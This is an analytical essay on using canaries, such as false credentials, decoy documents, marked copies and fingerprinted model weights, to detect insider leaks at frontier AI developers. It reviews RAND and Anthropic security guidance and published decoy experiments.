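# Planted canaries as a way to detect insider leaks at frontier AI developers

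## What canaries are and what an AI developer would protect with them

In information security, a canary is anything a defender plants so that its use, or its appearance outside the organisation, signals a leak. It may be a password that opens nothing, a hospital record for a patient who doesn't exist, or a copy of a real memo with one phrase changed. Defenders have used canaries against computer intruders since the 1980s. Canaries are also an appealing defence against insiders, meaning employees, contractors and partners with legitimate access to an organisation's systems.

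Insiders don't need to break in, and *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) notes that their attacks are often harder to detect than an outsider's. A researcher who opens a training script to sell it leaves the same log entry as a colleague who opens it to fix a bug. A canary avoids this problem, at least in principle, because nobody has an honest reason to touch it, so the defender doesn't have to sort honest uses from dishonest ones.

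The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold several kinds of secrets that an insider might take. These include model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), methods for building better models, and unpublished information about how safe and secure the models are. Whether canaries can detect an insider who takes these secrets depends a good deal on whether the insider has to search for them.

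### Where the idea came from

In February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on a security mailing list that defenders could plant false accounts and documents as well as honeypots, which are decoy computers set out for intruders to attack. He called these plants "honeytokens". Lance Spitzner, a specialist in honeypots, replied, "This is something I never thought of" (Spitzner, 2003). That July, Spitzner described the idea in an article for the security company Symantec (2003) and pointed out that only the word was new. Map-makers were said to put false towns on their maps to catch copyists, and Cliff Stoll had planted files to track a German hacker who turned out to be selling secrets to the KGB.

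Spitzner's best-known example is a hospital. Its database may hold millions of records and have hundreds of authorised users, and working out who may look at which record is laborious and produces many false alarms. So the hospital adds a fake record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. No doctor or nurse needs it, so an employee who opens it was most likely browsing. Spitzner expected honeytokens to be used mainly against insiders, because they know the environment and can reach the files where honeytokens are planted. But he also warned that an employee who opens a false research plan may simply be confused, and that the organisation would need other evidence of intent.

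Spitzner used "honeytoken" for any kind of planted data. In the narrower sense, a honeytoken is a false credential, record or link that raises an alert when someone uses it. A false file made to attract a person searching for secrets is a decoy document.

### From planting to alert

A false cloud credential is about the simplest canary to set up. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, describes how to do this with Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst. The defender requests a key to Amazon's cloud, supplies an email address for alerts, and saves the key where a thief would look, such as in a backup file beside the real credentials. The key looks real but gives access to nothing of value. When somebody copies it and tries it, Thinkst's Amazon logs record the attempt, and the defender receives an alert about 2 to 30 minutes later. The alert can include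 the time, the internet address the attempt came from and the type of software that made it, but it doesn't include a name. If the address belongs to a café or a rented server, the log of who opened the folder may be more useful for identifying the person.

(False links work in the same way, but Zeltser calls them the noisiest kind of token. People click on links, and indexing software fetches every link it meets.)

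A decoy document can alert the defender earlier, when someone opens it. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* describes a system that Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues built at Columbia University to produce such files in bulk, mostly documents such as tax forms and receipts. The user downloads a few and leaves them among real files. Each contains a beacon, a hidden element that contacts the defender's server when the file is opened. In the Word version, the beacon is a remote image. Word requests the image from the server, and the request includes the computer's internet address and a code unique to that document. The server then emails whoever planted the file. At an AI developer, the decoy might be a fake training recipe for the next model.

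Beacons depend on the software used to open the file. In the Columbia tests, they worked in Adobe's reader and usually in Microsoft Word, but not in the other programs. Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *WiP: Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception*, add that a beacon may never fire if the file is opened offline. Bowen and colleagues also put false bank and email logins in the decoy's text, reasoning that a thief who reads the file without setting off the beacon may still try the password.

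A marked copy, by contrast, is a real document. Suppose 40 people need to read an internal report on a failed safety test. The developer finds six places where either of two wordings would do, and gives each reader a different combination. This allows 2⁶ = 64 versions, enough for all 40 readers. The marks don't alert the developer when a reader opens, prints or forwards the report. But if a newspaper publishes the text, the developer can compare those six places with its list and identify the copy the text came from.

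This practice is called a canary trap, and it also works when the versions differ in a false fact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes this second kind, in which a developer plants "slightly altered training recipes, parameter settings, or internal documentation" and then watches for them outside the company.

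Fingerprinting extends the idea to model weights. Before giving a copy to a team or a partner, the developer alters it slightly so that a secret input produces a prearranged answer, different for each copy. If an unknown company later sells access to a model that seems similar, the developer can send it the secret input. If the answer assigned to copy 7 comes back, the company is probably running copy 7. The developer can instead put a recognisable statistical pattern in the weights, but this is harder to check because doing so generally requires the weights file. Both methods can detect a leak only after someone suspects a particular model and tests it.

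### Early and late alerts

A canary might expose a leak when the insider accesses it, when data leaves the company's network, or when the material turns up outside. Detecting the data as it leaves requires a sensor on the network. Spitzner's example was a fake credit card number, long enough that it would hardly ever occur by chance, with a rule that raised an alert whenever the number crossed the network. Bowen and colleagues hid a unique pattern of words in their decoys for the same purpose. Both methods fail if the sensor can't read the traffic, for example because the sender encrypted it.

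| Canary | When the defender can learn of the leak | Where the evidence leads |
|---|---|---|
| False credential | When someone tries it, from inside or after the theft | An internet address, sometimes an account |
| Decoy document with logged access | When someone opens or copies it | The account that did so |
| Beacon in a document | On opening, if the software and connection allow it | A computer's internet address |
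| Hidden marker in a file | When the file crosses the network in readable form | The machine that sent it |
| Marked copy | When the text appears outside | The person or group that received that copy |
| Fingerprinted model | When the developer tests a suspect model | The team, partner or server that held that copy |

Only the marked copy leads directly to a person, and only if the developer gave every reader a separate version. Even then, it identifies the recipient, who may have lent the document to a colleague or left a laptop open. Spitzner's scheme for catching people who read executives' email has the same limitation. Each vice-president's mailbox gets a message with a different false login, so a login attempt reveals whose mailbox someone has been reading, but not who that person is.

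Accounts are even weaker evidence. Bowen and colleagues divide inside attackers into traitors, who use their own credentials, and masqueraders, who use someone else's. An alert tied to an account identifies a traitor but implicates a masquerader's victim.

The harm from a late alert depends on what has already been taken. If a developer learns within half an hour that someone has tried a false key to its weight storage, it may still be able to stop the theft. But by the time it recognises its fingerprint in someone else's model, it has lost the weights and can at most hope to find out who took them.

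### What there is to take

Weights are the largest of the three assets and the easiest to keep in one place. RAND (2024) estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and expected that size to grow, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Even RAND's second-lowest security level keeps weights on servers and off laptops. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the "low tens", while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable, which suggests that the number at some developers was much higher. OpenAI said in October 2023 that the weights of its unreleased models stayed with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

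A thief who wants weights therefore has to move a very large file off a small number of machines. Limits on outgoing traffic would provide much of the protection against this without any deception. A developer could add canaries: false credentials for the storage system, decoy weight files, and fingerprints on the copies that partners hold.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind better models, are valuable but much harder to define. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Anyone with the computers to run a stolen model can use it immediately, while a stolen method is useful only to someone who can train models, but it can improve every model that person trains afterwards.

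An insight may take up tens of thousands of lines of code or just a few sentences. The same training recipe can sit in a code repository, an internal document, a slide for executives and the memories of the people who wrote it. More people also need to know such insights than need to read a model's weights. RAND's earlier study says that this is true of a model's architecture, by a wide margin, and that an engineer could carry the architecture out in their head. Even the most valuable ideas can be small enough to leak in conversation. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran in 2025 said that something like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

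No canary detects that chat, because each one depends on an event the defender can observe, such as a login, a file opening, a pattern in network traffic or a text in print. The researcher at the party opened the real document months ago, for work, and is now talking from memory. The researcher doesn't use a false key, and any distinctive phrasing in their copy will be lost in the retelling.

A false fact is a partial exception because, unlike a marked phrase, it survives being spoken aloud. If a researcher's version of the recipe contains a wrong parameter setting, the researcher may pass that setting on. But the developer would have to give false numbers to somebody whose job may involve using them, and then find out what number a competitor has written in its private notes. That seems difficult unless the recipient publishes what they hear.

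Safety details are mostly short documents, such as unpublished test results, incident reports, safeguard designs and plans for protecting the weights. Their readership probably varies more than that of the other two assets, since an incident report may go to engineers, lawyers, executives and outside evaluators, while few people need the security plan. Safety details can also leak in conversation, but a journalist or regulator will often want the document itself as proof, and a marked copy can help identify who leaked it. Of the three assets, safety details are the one whose disclosure is most likely to serve the public, so a canary meant to catch a thief may also expose someone trying to give a warning.

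### Who takes it

Homoliak and colleagues collected about a dozen definitions of "insider". Most are based on legitimate access, and some include business partners and former employees. For an AI developer, five kinds of people are relevant.

A spy works for a foreign state or a rival, and either joined the company to do so or was bribed or coerced later. A departing employee takes work to their next job, perhaps without considering it theft. Someone who talks to the press may want to inform the public or take revenge. A whistleblower reports danger or wrongdoing, inside or outside the company, and may have legal protection. A careless worker reveals too much in a conference talk without meaning any harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat careless talk as a major risk that technical controls alone can't address, and their experts thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit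 former employees.

These categories overlap, and a press source may well also be a whistleblower. Homoliak and colleagues follow existing taxonomies in classifying whistleblowers as malicious insiders, but say they do so only to categorize incidents and take no position on the ethics. A marked copy would produce the same alert in all five cases.

A decoy's success depends more on whether the insider goes searching. *Implementing Honeytokens, Honeynets, and Honeytraps With Zero Budget*, a practitioner's guide, recommends putting a tempting false directory where people would find it only by exploring, not during normal work. That could catch a contractor who searches the shared drives for anything about weights, a spy with orders to collect other teams' methods, or a masquerader who doesn't know where the victim keeps things. It won't catch an engineer who leaves with the training code they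 edited every day for two years, because that engineer knows which files are real and has no need to open any others. Bowen and colleagues tested their decoys on strangers using borrowed accounts, and conceded that they didn't yet have a good way to evaluate the system on traitors.

How much a triggered decoy reveals also depends on how the company shares information. If researchers freely read one another's notes as part of the job, a decoy in a shared folder will mostly catch people who are curious. Trying to open files outside one's own area is more suspicious when each person can see only what their work requires, the arrangement at the centre of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' advice. If an insider never tries this, the developer is left with marked copies and fingerprinted models, which can't reveal a leak until the material is already out.

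## What AI developers and their advisers say about deception

In two studies, RAND advises AI developers to use deception, in one to protect model weights and in the other to protect algorithmic insights. Both studies rest on expert opinion about what a well-protected company would do, and RAND's researchers did not test any traps themselves. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it used honeypots, but as part of a security standard that did not cover the employees best placed to steal weights.

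### Five levels of protection

RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes and described a level of security that should stop each one. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000; level 2, a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000; level 3, about ten experienced hackers with several months and $1 million; level 4, a team of 100 with a year, $10 million and the help of a state; and level 5, 1,000 people with up to $1 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same classes in their study of insights.

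Ordinary insiders belong to level 3. They have far less money and skill than a criminal hacking group, but they already have access, and RAND judged that defending against either takes about the same investment. An employee planted by a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address that threat at levels 4 and 5. The table lists the measures most relevant to insiders from the two studies.

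| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A lone professional | Sharing research only with people who need it; exit procedures; protection for staff who report security concerns |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees | Background screening; software that flags unusual behaviour; spot checks; honeypots |
| 4 | Foreign intelligence agencies | Canary traps; markers for each user or team; two-person access; surveillance of staff who handle critical secrets |
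| 5 | The top-priority operations of the strongest states | Security clearances; travel restrictions; no remote work |

### Canary traps for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list canary traps under "deliberate misinformation" in a two-sentence entry. They write that an altered recipe found outside the company should help show which "user, group, or compartment" it came from. (A compartment is a set of secrets that only named people may see.) The entry doesn't cover how many variants to make, where to watch for them, or what to do when one appears.

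A separate entry at the same level calls for markers, unique to each user or team, in copies of critical data. These copies needn't contain anything false, which matters to honest staff because a researcher may act on a wrong parameter setting but isn't harmed by a reworded sentence. Some marking could start earlier, since the level 3 rules for handling documents mention watermarks, but they don't specify whether each reader's watermark should be different.

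It seems odd that a trap for leakers should sit one level above the protections meant for ordinary insiders. Taken literally, the placement means that a company could probably stop a disgruntled employee without canary traps, by using screening, monitoring and compartments. I wouldn't

 lean heavily on that reading, though, because the levels are bundles of measures and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank the measures within a level. They also warn against using the lists as a compliance checklist and describe them as a rough "center of mass" of expert judgment.

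Whistleblower protection comes two levels before canary traps, so a company that followed the levels in order would have a safe reporting channel before it planted false recipes. But the whistleblower entry covers only staff who report security concerns, including abuses by insiders. It doesn't mention employees who believe a model is dangerous.

RAND consulted 20 experts around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended and ten contributed remotely, and the researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. Three participants specialised in attacks that work through people, such as bribery and recruitment. One was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The participants rated which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that looked too weak or too strong.

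Expert ratings are a reasonable way to draw up a list of measures when almost nobody publishes data, but they record what experts expected to happen. A canary trap could be on the list because it works or because it is a familiar idea from espionage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a government standard where one directly covers a measure, but they cite none for canary traps.

### Honeypots for weights

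RAND's earlier study also recommends deception, and at a lower security level. At level 3, RAND calls for "effective honeypots," such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use. Anyone who opens the files sets off an alert. At level 4, RAND recommends higher-quality honeypots with heavy monitoring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their levels on top of these, so a company that has reached level 3 in protecting its insights should already have honeypots.

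The fake weights would catch an outsider who has broken into the network, and perhaps an employee without access who searches for weights, but not an engineer who already works with the real ones.

In its recommendation, RAND adds in parentheses that honeypots are controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective", but it gives no reasons. The sceptics may have thought that skilled attackers recognise decoys, or that security teams should spend their time on something else. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats, so the doubts may have been more about hackers than employees.

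RAND also recommends that most employees not know which honeypots are in use. At the same level, it recommends that they know the company monitors how they use the weights, because this may deter theft. A company can follow both recommendations by disclosing the monitoring but not where the honeypots are.

### Anthropic's traps, and the insiders its standard left out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, tied stronger protections to more dangerous models. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard applied, for example, to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its methods for detecting attackers included "laying traps for potential attackers",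 and Anthropic expected its monitoring to include "intruder deception techniques".

Anthropic applied the standard that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. One sentence says that technology "such as honeypots" helps to identify threats proactively, and a summary table lists "deception technology". Anthropic doesn't say how many honeypots it had, what they imitated, or whether anyone had accessed one.

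The standard covered employees, but a footnote in the policy excluded an important group of them, "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined these as people who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request time-limited access. It also excluded insiders whom a state had compromised. It promised "robust controls" against basic insiders, whom it defined as people without even temporary access to those systems.

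This definition of sophistication depends on access, not skill. It would count a careless researcher who could request temporary access as sophisticated and a cunning thief in the finance department as basic. The honeypots were therefore part of a standard aimed at people who would have to search for a way to the weights, who are also the people a decoy is most likely to catch.

Anthropic still had checks on these people, even though they were out of scope. For instance, its two-person approval system applied to the employees who asked for access to weights. But Anthropic didn't claim that its protections would stop them, and said it would strengthen those protections as it prepared for higher levels.

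The standard was also limited to weights. Anthropic said a broader security programme protected its other intellectual property, but its references to traps and honeypots don't show whether it planted any among its training recipes or safety documents. Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, so these documents reflect its position in May 2025.

### Approval by a second person

A developer can spend its security budget and staff time on measures other than canaries, such as requiring a second person's approval. Under the system Anthropic described, an employee who needed access to model weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get someone else's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expired automatically.

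RAND recommends something similar at level 3. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. RAND also suggests limiting the number of people who can make such copies to 20.

Requiring a colleague to approve access requests can prevent a theft that a canary could only reveal. A thief then needs either an accomplice or a believable excuse, which is recorded. But a colleague who approves requests all day may stop reading them, and a thief whose job requires access will have legitimate reasons to ask.

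Two-person access suits weights better than ideas, because few people need direct access to the weights and they don't need it all the time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still recommend it for the most sensitive insights, at level 4. Applying it to every research note would nearly halt work.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 1 megabyte a second, a 1-terabyte file takes a million seconds to transfer, or about 11.6 days. RAND gives a much stricter example of 400 kilobytes an hour for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. The table compares the two rates for files of various illustrative sizes. The code entry is based on 50,000 lines of about 40 characters each.

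| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | About 285 years |
| Compressed weights | 100 gigabytes | 28 hours | About 29 years |
| Training code | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds | 5 hours |
| Written training recipe | 20 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | 3 minutes |

The table includes compressed weights because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Models can still perform well when each weight is stored in four bits, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size.

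This margin matters for another of RAND's examples, in which at most 50 approved researcher accounts each have a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte. A thief using one account would need 100 months to remove 100 gigabytes. If all 50 account holders worked together, or one intruder controlled all the accounts, it would take two months. At level 5, RAND limits the total leaving the isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month, so removing 100 gigabytes would also take two months.

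RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would barely interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Anthropic had put limits in place by May 2025 but called them preliminary and said this control was more experimental than its others. It hoped eventually to make the limits strict enough that a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before being detected. Setting them had already helped by forcing Anthropic to learn how data was leaving its systems.

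Canaries and limits on outbound data can support each other in protecting model weights. The limits stretch a theft over days or years, and during that time an alert from a false credential could reveal it. Unusual traffic could also reveal it, even if the thief never touches a decoy. If the limits work, canaries add a second chance of detection to a defence that is already strong.

Canaries can contribute more for the items in the bottom rows of the table, because limits protect those items poorly. Any limit loose enough to let people work will also let out a 20-kilobyte recipe or an incident report, and the recipe may be on an ordinary laptop where the limit doesn't apply.

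### Watching people and searching the records

Behavioural monitoring and reports from colleagues can raise suspicion without any planted material. According to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. This supports making it easy for staff to report concerns, but it doesn't show how many innocent employees behave the same way, and the figure excludes thieves who were never caught.

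After a secret appears in the press, a developer can search its own records for the source. OpenAI has reportedly used a custom version of ChatGPT to match news stories to internal files and the people who had access to them. Such a tool can partly replace marked copies. It requires no preparation beyond good record-keeping, gives staff no false information, and can find a match even when a journalist has paraphrased the document.

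Its weakness is that it can only show who opened the files. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and three leaked stories each match a file that 300 of them have opened. If opening one file made an employee no more likely to open the others, about three innocent employees would have opened all three by chance (3,000 × 0.1³ = 3). In practice, members of a team read the same files, so the list of people who opened all three would probably be longer. The source may not be on it if they heard the news from a colleague.

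Marked copies can distinguish between readers whose access records look identical, if the leaked text keeps the marks. The search tool is more useful when the marks are lost, so a developer might sensibly use both. For leaks to the press, this makes the search tool a closer alternative to canaries than approval rules or data limits are.

### What a published policy can't show

A company has good reason to keep its canaries secret. An employee who knows which weight file is fake will avoid it, and one who knows that each copy of a report is worded differently can rewrite it before passing it on. A developer that followed RAND's advice would conceal its honeypots from most of its staff, let alone the public, so a developer's silence about canaries is weak evidence that it has none.

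A brief public mention is not much more informative. A company with hundreds of well-placed decoys and a company with two neglected ones could both publish the sentence that Anthropic did, because announcing that traps exist takes almost no effort and may deter some thieves. Neither a policy nor a list of controls shows how often the alerts go off, how many are false, or whether anyone investigates them.

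Developers could test some of this in private. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required plans for audits that it expected to check how well a sample of its controls worked and report the findings to management. RAND's level 3 includes hiring an outside team, giving it employee credentials, and having it act as an insider. Such a team could try to steal a recipe or a set of weights and record whether the attempt set off a canary and how quickly anyone responded. A developer could then publish the share of test thefts that its canaries caught, and the number of false alarms over the same period, without revealing where the canaries were.

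## Experiments with decoy files and false records

Researchers have staged thefts to test decoys since at least 2009, mostly with students or strangers playing the thieves. In the best-controlled trials, decoys exposed everyone who had to search an unfamiliar computer or network. Only one experiment gave people legitimate access to records and then tempted them to misuse it, and none tested decoys against people stealing from their own work files.

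### What a decoy needs

Bowen and colleagues, the Columbia group that built the generator of fake tax forms and receipts, began by defining what makes a good decoy. A believable decoy is one that people can't tell from a real document. To measure this, they proposed a guessing game in which a person sees a decoy beside a real document and tries to pick the real one. Someone who can't tell the difference will be right half the time, so for a perfect decoy:

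Pr(the person picks the real document) = 1/2

A decoy is enticing if a thief is as likely to choose it as the documents they came for. It is conspicuous if the thief can reach it in a few steps, as with a file on the desktop. Opening or using it should reliably raise an alert. Decoys should also vary enough that a thief who has recognised a hundred of them is no better at recognising the next.

Decoys shouldn't interfere with honest users' work, and those users should always be able to tell decoys from real files.

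These requirements conflict because, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledged, honest users are more likely to mistake a decoy for a real document when it is more enticing and believable. The owner of a personal computer can avoid this problem by using private knowledge to recognize the decoys. One student in a later Columbia study named a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he knew nobody called Sylvia, which a stranger couldn't have guessed.

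Warning honest users about decoys doesn't work in a shared research folder. If 50 people use the folder, the developer has to tell all of them that a training recipe is false, and one of them may be the thief. Bowen and colleagues wanted decoys to resemble encryption, where knowing the method doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key, but they described achieving this against highly privileged insiders as an open problem.

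How believable a decoy must be also depends on who finds it. In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) ranked believability last among the properties a decoy needs to catch masqueraders. A masquerader, who is using someone else's account, has no legitimate reason to open any of the files, so the alert comes before they can judge the contents. An employee may have legitimate reasons to open many files, so the evidence against them is that they took or used the information. If they recognise a decoy as false, they will not take or use it. An AI developer therefore needs its most believable decoys for the employees best able to spot mistakes in them.

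### Strangers in someone else's files

For their own test, Bowen and colleagues set up Linux machines with accounts for three fictitious users. The accounts held 50 to 100 files in all, including real personal data with the names changed. The researchers added decoys with names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card", then posted logins for the machines on web forums, as if a novice had revealed them by accident.

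Twenty people logged in during the first week. Almost all of them viewed decoys among their first few files, but only five set off an alarm, either by trying the false Gmail or university logins inside the decoys or by changing a password. Reading a decoy didn't trigger an alarm because the researchers had left beacons out of this test. They also couldn't tell thieves from curious visitors, so five out of 20 isn't a detection rate for thieves. The result does suggest that a canary that depends on someone using a false password will miss many people who read the file.

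Ben Salem measured decoy openings directly in two studies, which also appeared in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), a paper with Salvatore Stolfo. Software on each computer identified decoys by a hidden tag and raised an alert when any program read, copied or compressed one.

In the first study, 52 computer science students planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys on their own computers and then worked normally for about a week. Every alert counted as a false alarm, except those in the first hour, when students were still arranging the files. In the second study, 40 people played masqueraders looking for information to steal. They searched a lab computer with more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained personal information useful for fraud or identity theft. Ben Salem put the decoys in the folders that the students in the first study had chosen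 most often.

| Decoys planted | False alarms from 13 owners in about a week | Alerts from 10 masqueraders | Average time to a masquerader's first alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

All 40 masqueraders touched a decoy within ten minutes, and 17 did so in the first minute. If decoys caught 90 per cent of similar people on the same computer, the chance of catching all 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, so the true rate was probably higher.

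Ben Salem considered 20 decoys the best compromise. They caught people about as quickly as 40 did, with a quarter of the false alarms.

The decoys' location mattered more than their content. The three that masqueraders were most likely to open were all in folders on the desktop. One of these was a medical test result. More masqueraders opened it than opened payment receipts stored elsewhere, although most of them wanted financial information. Nine of the 40 decoys were never opened.

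The two slowest detections took about ten minutes and happened on computers with 30 and 40 decoys. One masquerader wanted online banking details and went to the browser's bookmarks, while the other expected to find the valuable files under the administrator's account. Most of the decoys were in the victim's document folders, so adding more there wouldn't have caught either person sooner.

Placement also affected the number of false alarms. The Downloads folder produced the most, with nine, eight of them from one student. The music folder came second, probably because media players scanned it for new songs. Although the students knew which files were false, their software could still open them.

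Ben Salem also tested whether alerts reflected an intention to steal. Three groups of ten people used a computer with 30 decoys. One group had a malicious task, one a benign task and one a neutral task. People with the malicious task touched decoys nine times on average, and the others almost never did. This is good evidence that decoys can distinguish a thief from someone who borrows a colleague's computer for an innocent reason. It is weaker evidence about employees who browse shared folders out of professional curiosity, since none of the tasks involved exploring a colleague's research.

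Few other researchers had tested honeytokens on people. *Towards Identifying Human Actions, Intent, and Severity of APT Attacks* (Chacon, McKeown and Macfarlane, 2020) listed several earlier proposals that were published without evidence that they worked in practice. In the paper's own experiment, one professional security tester attacked a decoy web server for about an hour and a half.

### Tempting people with legitimate access

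*Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (Shabtai and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment closest to an employee's situation. As Landsborough and colleagues describe it, students played bankers who earned a commission for approving loans. They could earn a larger commission by misusing an application and referring the customer to a private lender. The researchers added false applications that offered large commissions. When these made up 20 per cent of the list, the researchers detected all the loans that students diverted.

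These students had to read the applications to do their job, so the suspicious act was diverting a false application rather than opening it. The rules forbade diverting any application, whether or not the customer existed. An AI developer would need to watch for a similar act that no honest worker performs, such as sending an unpublished recipe to a personal email account.

The 20 per cent figure is harder to copy. Suppose a dishonest banker picks applications at random from a long list in which a fifth are false. The chance of diverting *k* loans without picking a fake is 0.8ᵏ, which is 80 per cent for one loan, 33 per cent for five and about 1 per cent for 20. Fakes that offer unusually large commissions should catch people sooner, but the method still works best against someone who steals repeatedly.

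A developer could hardly falsify a fifth of its training recipes. If one document in 100 were false, a thief who took 50 at random would avoid every fake about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A thief looking for a particular method wouldn't choose at random, and might need only one document.

In a separate test, Shabtai and colleagues found that software could generate false records that people struggled to tell from real ones. These records have a fairly regular form, with fields such as age, country and job title. A training recipe, however, has to make technical sense as a whole, and its reader may be able to check it by running an experiment.

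### Announcing the traps

A company might want to tell employees that it uses canaries, either to deter theft or because it thinks staff should know. Shabtai and colleagues tested such a warning by telling some participants in advance that the database contained honeytokens, which would be monitored for misuse. To the researchers' surprise, these participants behaved no differently from the others, so the warning neither helped them avoid the honeytokens nor discouraged misuse.

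*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa Study, the largest test of a warning. The participants were red teamers, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the network also had 50 decoy machines. The decoys looked real in a scan, but every attempt to break into them failed.

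Within each half, the researchers told some participants, "There may be deception on the network." The final analysis covered 123 people in the four resulting groups. The table compares the two groups that faced decoys, each with 30 people.

| Measure | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first decoy alert | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Average number of decoys selected as targets in the main attack tool | 1.7 | 3.4 |
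| People who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 | 11 |
| Average alerts for a well-known attack on real machines | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The warned group set off a decoy sooner and made less progress against the real machines. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants went looking for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." That participant was the only one who correctly identified any decoys, but also mistook several real machines for fakes.

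Fewer of the warned attackers tried to log in to a decoy, so a company that relied only on login attempts for its alerts might catch fewer people after announcing its decoys. But the warned group produced more alerts overall, averaging about 19,700 per person compared with 12,100 without the warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues concluded that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, whereas an earlier survey they cite found hidden deception more effective.

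The results also suggest that the wording of a warning matters. In a pilot study, participants told specifically to expect decoy systems were slower to begin. The vaguer warning in the main study seems to have led participants to look for decoys instead.

A false warning had little measurable effect. On the network without decoys, participants who received the warning generated an average of 3.8 alerts for attacks on real machines, compared with 3.9 for those who didn't. Some still blamed their failures on traps that didn't exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that a false warning would work better on a messier, more realistic network, where attackers could mistake ordinary faults for deception.

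In the groups with decoys, every participant set off an alert before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. This result is less impressive than it sounds because any data sent to a decoy raised an alert, and attackers usually begin by scanning the whole network.

The study also can't show whether announcing canaries deters theft. The red teamers had agreed to attack the network and faced no penalty for setting off a decoy. An employee who hears about canaries can decide not to steal, or to take only familiar files. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would probably behave differently if they faced real consequences.

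Together, the two studies support telling staff that canaries exist while keeping their identities and locations secret. Even after the announcement, people looking for something to steal will probably still come across the canaries. A developer shouldn't count on the announcement to prevent theft, and its effect on honest employees' morale is a separate question.

### Decoys written by machines

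Producing decoys in bulk can make them easier to recognise. Landsborough and colleagues cite researchers who could identify tokens from the Canarytokens service by features many of them shared. Employees have a further advantage over outsiders because they know how the company names its servers, projects and files.

*PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a generator of the same name, designed to make false credentials fit a particular organisation. It uses fixed rules, not a language model, to insert details from a company profile, such as the domain, services and database names, into eight kinds of token.

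Weinberg compared 32 of these tokens with 32 generic ones, using a believability score between 0 and 1:

B = 0.2 × correct format + 0.3 × fit with the organisation + 0.2 × statistical realism + 0.3 × human acceptance

PHANTOM's tokens averaged 0.78 and the generic ones 0.58. The reported rise in human acceptance, from 6 per cent to 100 per cent, came from a formula that estimated what experts would accept, and no humans took part. The formula put more than half of its weight on fit with the organisation, which another rule measured partly by looking for the organisation's own terms. PHANTOM inserts those terms, so it was almost bound to score well. Tailoring tokens to the organisation is sensible, since a generic password file would look odd at an AI company, but Weinberg's results don't show that the tokens would fool an employee.

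In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write decoys. They wanted to detect a stolen document when someone gives it to an AI service for analysis. Each canary document carries a hidden identifier, which the service checks for before its model reads the text. If the service finds one, it can block the upload and notify the owner.

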